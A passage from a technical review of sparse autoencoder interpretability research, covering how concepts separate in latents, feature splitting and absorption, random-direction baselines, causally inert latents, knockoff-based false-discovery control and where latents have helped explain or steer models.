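SAE latents separate concepts better than ordinary neurons. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. For each concept in a labelled data set, it listed the 80 units with the highest average activation. With parts of speech as the concepts, about 38% of the neurons listed for Gemma appeared on every list. For an SAE with 16,000 latents, the figure was still about 18%.

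They also measured how much a unit's distribution of activations differs between concepts. Their separability score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The averages for Gemma were:

| Data set | Neurons | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
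| DBpedia (14 categories) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Named entities | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

A unit can score highly and still have more than one meaning. The hypothetical neuron for French and dogs would score about 0.96, although it responds to both. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this and argue that a neuron with clearly separate distributions may still count as monosemantic. Scores may also be inflated for large dictionaries, because a latent whose activations all come from one concept automatically scores 1, even if it activated on only one text.

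Their interventions are more persuasive. To remove a concept, they reduced each activation according to the probability that it came from that concept. Removing French from the hypothetical neuron would eliminate nearly all of an activation of 4 and half of an activation of 5. This method damaged the target concept more selectively in SAE latents than in neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the researchers set whole units to zero instead, latents did better in only 19 of 40. Latents evidently still mix concepts enough that it matters which part of their range is suppressed.

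### Splitting and absorption

A readable latent can also cover less than its name suggests. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied SAEs on Gemma-2-2B using a concept with an obvious right answer, the first letter of a word. One SAE split "starts with L" between a latent for lowercase l and another for uppercase L. They consider this kind of splitting fairly harmless because both parts are easy to identify. According to Shi and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues found a worse case in GPT-2, where a simple two-way distinction about word position was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme.

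Absorption is harder to notice. Another Gemma SAE had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" and was active on most such words, but not on "short", where a latent for that specific word was active instead. The "short" latent was only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

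Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the "short" latent carries the "starts with S" information by asking the model for the word's first letter. Setting this latent to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, while zeroing any other latent had little effect. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer reduced that preference.

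Absorption has the same cause as the dog and Border Collie example in the previous section, so a latent can recur in every training run and still have a misleading name. If a polysemantic neuron responds to words that start with S, its decomposition would attribute that response to the "starts with S" latent on most of those words, but to the "short" latent on the word "short". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, at average rates of up to about 35%, although Shi and colleagues caution that these rates depend on hand-set thresholds and a single spelling task.

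### Nearly random directions

Researchers usually use language models to judge latents in bulk. One model writes a description of a latent from the texts that activate it most, and another uses the description to predict which new texts will activate it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how much the resulting scores depend on what an SAE has learned. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with part of each SAE fixed at or kept close to its random starting values. One version fixed the decoder directions, and another fixed the encoder weights. The mildest version let the decoder directions move but required them to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

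The baselines nearly matched fully trained SAEs. On descriptions, where guessing gives 0.5, the baselines scored 0.87 and the SAEs 0.90. When a single latent had to detect a concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, respectively. On a causal test, which changes one fact about a city while leaving others alone, they were 0.73 and 0.72.

The closest results came mostly from the mildest version, whose directions are only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that start, so it can still learn a good deal. SAEs with completely fixed decoder directions did clearly worse, reconstructing 58% of the variance, against 85% for a fully trained SAE, and scoring about 0.6 on the causal test. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of latents had description scores above 0.7.

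Even so, directions this constrained scored 0.87, so a good description is weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own features. Good reconstruction is weak evidence too. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. One common type of SAE reconstructed about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as is likely in a language model, the TopK SAE recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent features.

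### Latents that never activate

A latent can have the right direction but never respond to its feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, looked for such cases in a toy network that compressed 32 features into eight neurons and kept 22 of the features. Bal trained a good TopK SAE and a deliberately poor one, each with 128 latents, and matched each feature to the latent with the closest direction, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 as recovery. Bal then presented each feature alone 500 times and called the matched latent causally inert if it never activated, because setting it to zero could not change anything.

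The good SAE recovered all 22 features, but two of the matched latents were inert despite similarities above 0.999. In the poor SAE, 17 of the 22 closest latents were inert. The paper's abstract describes this as 77% of recovered features, but only one of the 17 reached the 0.90 threshold. In a rerun with stricter numerical settings, the poor SAE recovered 18 features, three of which were matched to inert latents. The good SAE again had two inert matches out of 22.

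The two cases in the good SAE arose because the network had stored some features as opposite directions, such as features 1 and 8, and the SAE had one latent for their shared axis. That latent activated every time feature 1 was present and never for feature 8. The matching rule ignored signs, so it matched the latent to both features. A rule that accounted for sign would have reported feature 8 as missing. Opposite pairs explain every inert match in the rerun, so the audit is a stronger argument against ignoring signs than against trusting well-aligned latents.

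The inert latents could still be used for steering. Although the shared latent could not detect feature 8, forcing the latent to a negative value, which the SAE itself never produces, raised the network's output for that feature about 310 times as much as it changed the other outputs on average.

Bal also tested 83 concepts on a public SAE for GPT-2, with the threshold lowered to 0.5 because the true directions were unknown. Seven concepts had a match, and one of the seven matching latents was inert, but seven cases are too few to estimate how often this happens. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Someone who tested it on astronomy alone could easily have given it a misleading name.

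### Controlling false discoveries

With thousands of latents, some will match any concept by chance. If a researcher tested 512 latents for a link to sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, about 26 would appear linked even if none were. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every variable an artificial copy. The copies are correlated with each other and with the other variables just as the originals are, but they have no link of their own to the outcome.

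The test used 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and the 512 most active of about 32,000 latents in one layer of Pythia-70M. Enkhbayar trained a classifier to predict the labels from the latents and their copies together. Each latent's score is

W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its copy|

For a latent with no link to sentiment, the copy is as likely to win as the original, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents below −t therefore estimates how many of those above t are there by luck. The method chooses the smallest t for which

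(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

This gave a threshold of 0.158 and kept 129 latents. On average, at most about 13 of these should be false discoveries. The guarantee assumes that the copies match the latents' distribution. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, which is a doubtful choice for coefficients that are never negative and often exactly zero.

Enkhbayar concludes that about 75% of the latents examined are noise or spurious correlations, but the test cannot support that conclusion because it only measures whether a latent helps to predict sentiment once the others are known. A good latent for French would fail, and so might one that duplicates another sentiment latent. Passing also doesn't show that a latent is interpretable, since the test involves no description of what it responds to. The method would suit a polysemantic neuron better if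 the outcome were a label for one of the neuron's supposed features, such as dogs. A researcher could then test which latents carry information about dogs before adding up their contributions to the neuron.

### What counts as success

These tests reflect what SAE researchers count as success, which differs from what statisticians look for in a membership model:

| Question | Membership models | Sparse autoencoders |
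|---|---|---|
| Does it fit? | Predictive scores and comparisons with simulated data | Reconstruction error |
| Can people read it? | Experts name the components, and topics are tested for coherence | A language model describes latents and predicts their activations |
| Does it match outside knowledge? | Player positions, the monks' factions | Known features in artificial data |
| Does it affect anything? | Seldom tested | Researchers remove or amplify latents |

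Expert naming needs an equivalent of the random baseline but doesn't have one. Shi and colleagues report that in the study by Bolukbasi and colleagues mentioned in the first section, annotators found a pattern in the top examples of 80% of the model's own units and 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of random sets of sentences. Statisticians could run a similar check by shuffling each statistic among the players, fitting the model again and asking experts to name the results. Intruder tests, which Girrbach and Akata used for SAE-based topics, are a partial safeguard because they have a right answer.

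Description scores can also be checked against a right answer, but they don't measure whether the network uses the latent. Other automatic measures can be worse. Chanin tested one of them, a SAEBench measure of how well latents isolate a concept, on artificial data with known features. The measure ranked an "oracle" dictionary, made of true directions with exact coefficients, below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Interventions come closest to showing what a latent does, provided researchers also measure what else changes.

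### Where latents have helped

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods rather than of SAEs. Random baselines do fail some tests. Shi and colleagues cite one that tested control over how GPT-2 works out who received an object in a sentence when only a few SAE latents are changed. An SAE with fixed random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. In a model trained on chess games, the best SAEs had latents that identified 48% of the tested board properties, against 11% for SAEs trained on a network with random weights, so they had learned real information about the board. They still missed much of it, since ordinary linear classifiers identified 98%.

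Explaining a model's behaviour can also take fewer latents than neurons. Marks and colleagues found that about 100 latents accounted for most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The comparison favours the latents, because the explanation using them also included the SAE's reconstruction errors, and removing some of these errors badly disrupted the model.

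To test readability in practice, the same researchers trained a classifier to recognise professions, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. A person read the 67 latents that influenced the classifier in Pythia-70M and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for the group with the worst results rose from 24% to 76%. Removing 55 random latents had no effect. In Gemma-2-2B the improvement was smaller, from 18% to 50%. The descriptions must have been roughly right for this to work, though the person knew in advance that gender was the false cue. The study did not compare the method with removing a direction fitted to gender.

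A single latent can have a large effect too. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48% of them when researchers added a harmful intent to the prompts. Suppressing one latent associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%. The report does not include broad tests for side effects.

SAE latents have done worse when researchers choose the concept in advance. On AxBench, which scores steering from 0 to 2, they averaged 0.17, compared with 0.24 for a simple difference between average activations and 0.89 for prompting. Part of the problem was the automatic descriptions used to choose latents. When Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled examples instead, SAEs came close to one of the benchmark's fine-tuning methods, though not to prompting. Supervised methods were also better than SAEs at detecting named concepts.

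An SAE's main advantage is that it can suggest features nobody thought to look for, which is what someone with an unexplained polysemantic neuron needs. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, some latents appeared to respond to security flaws in code and to sycophancy, and changing selected latents altered the model's output in the expected way. These examples were chosen because they succeeded, so they do not show how often an SAE reveals useful features that researchers would otherwise have missed. The benchmarks on named concepts do not measure this either.
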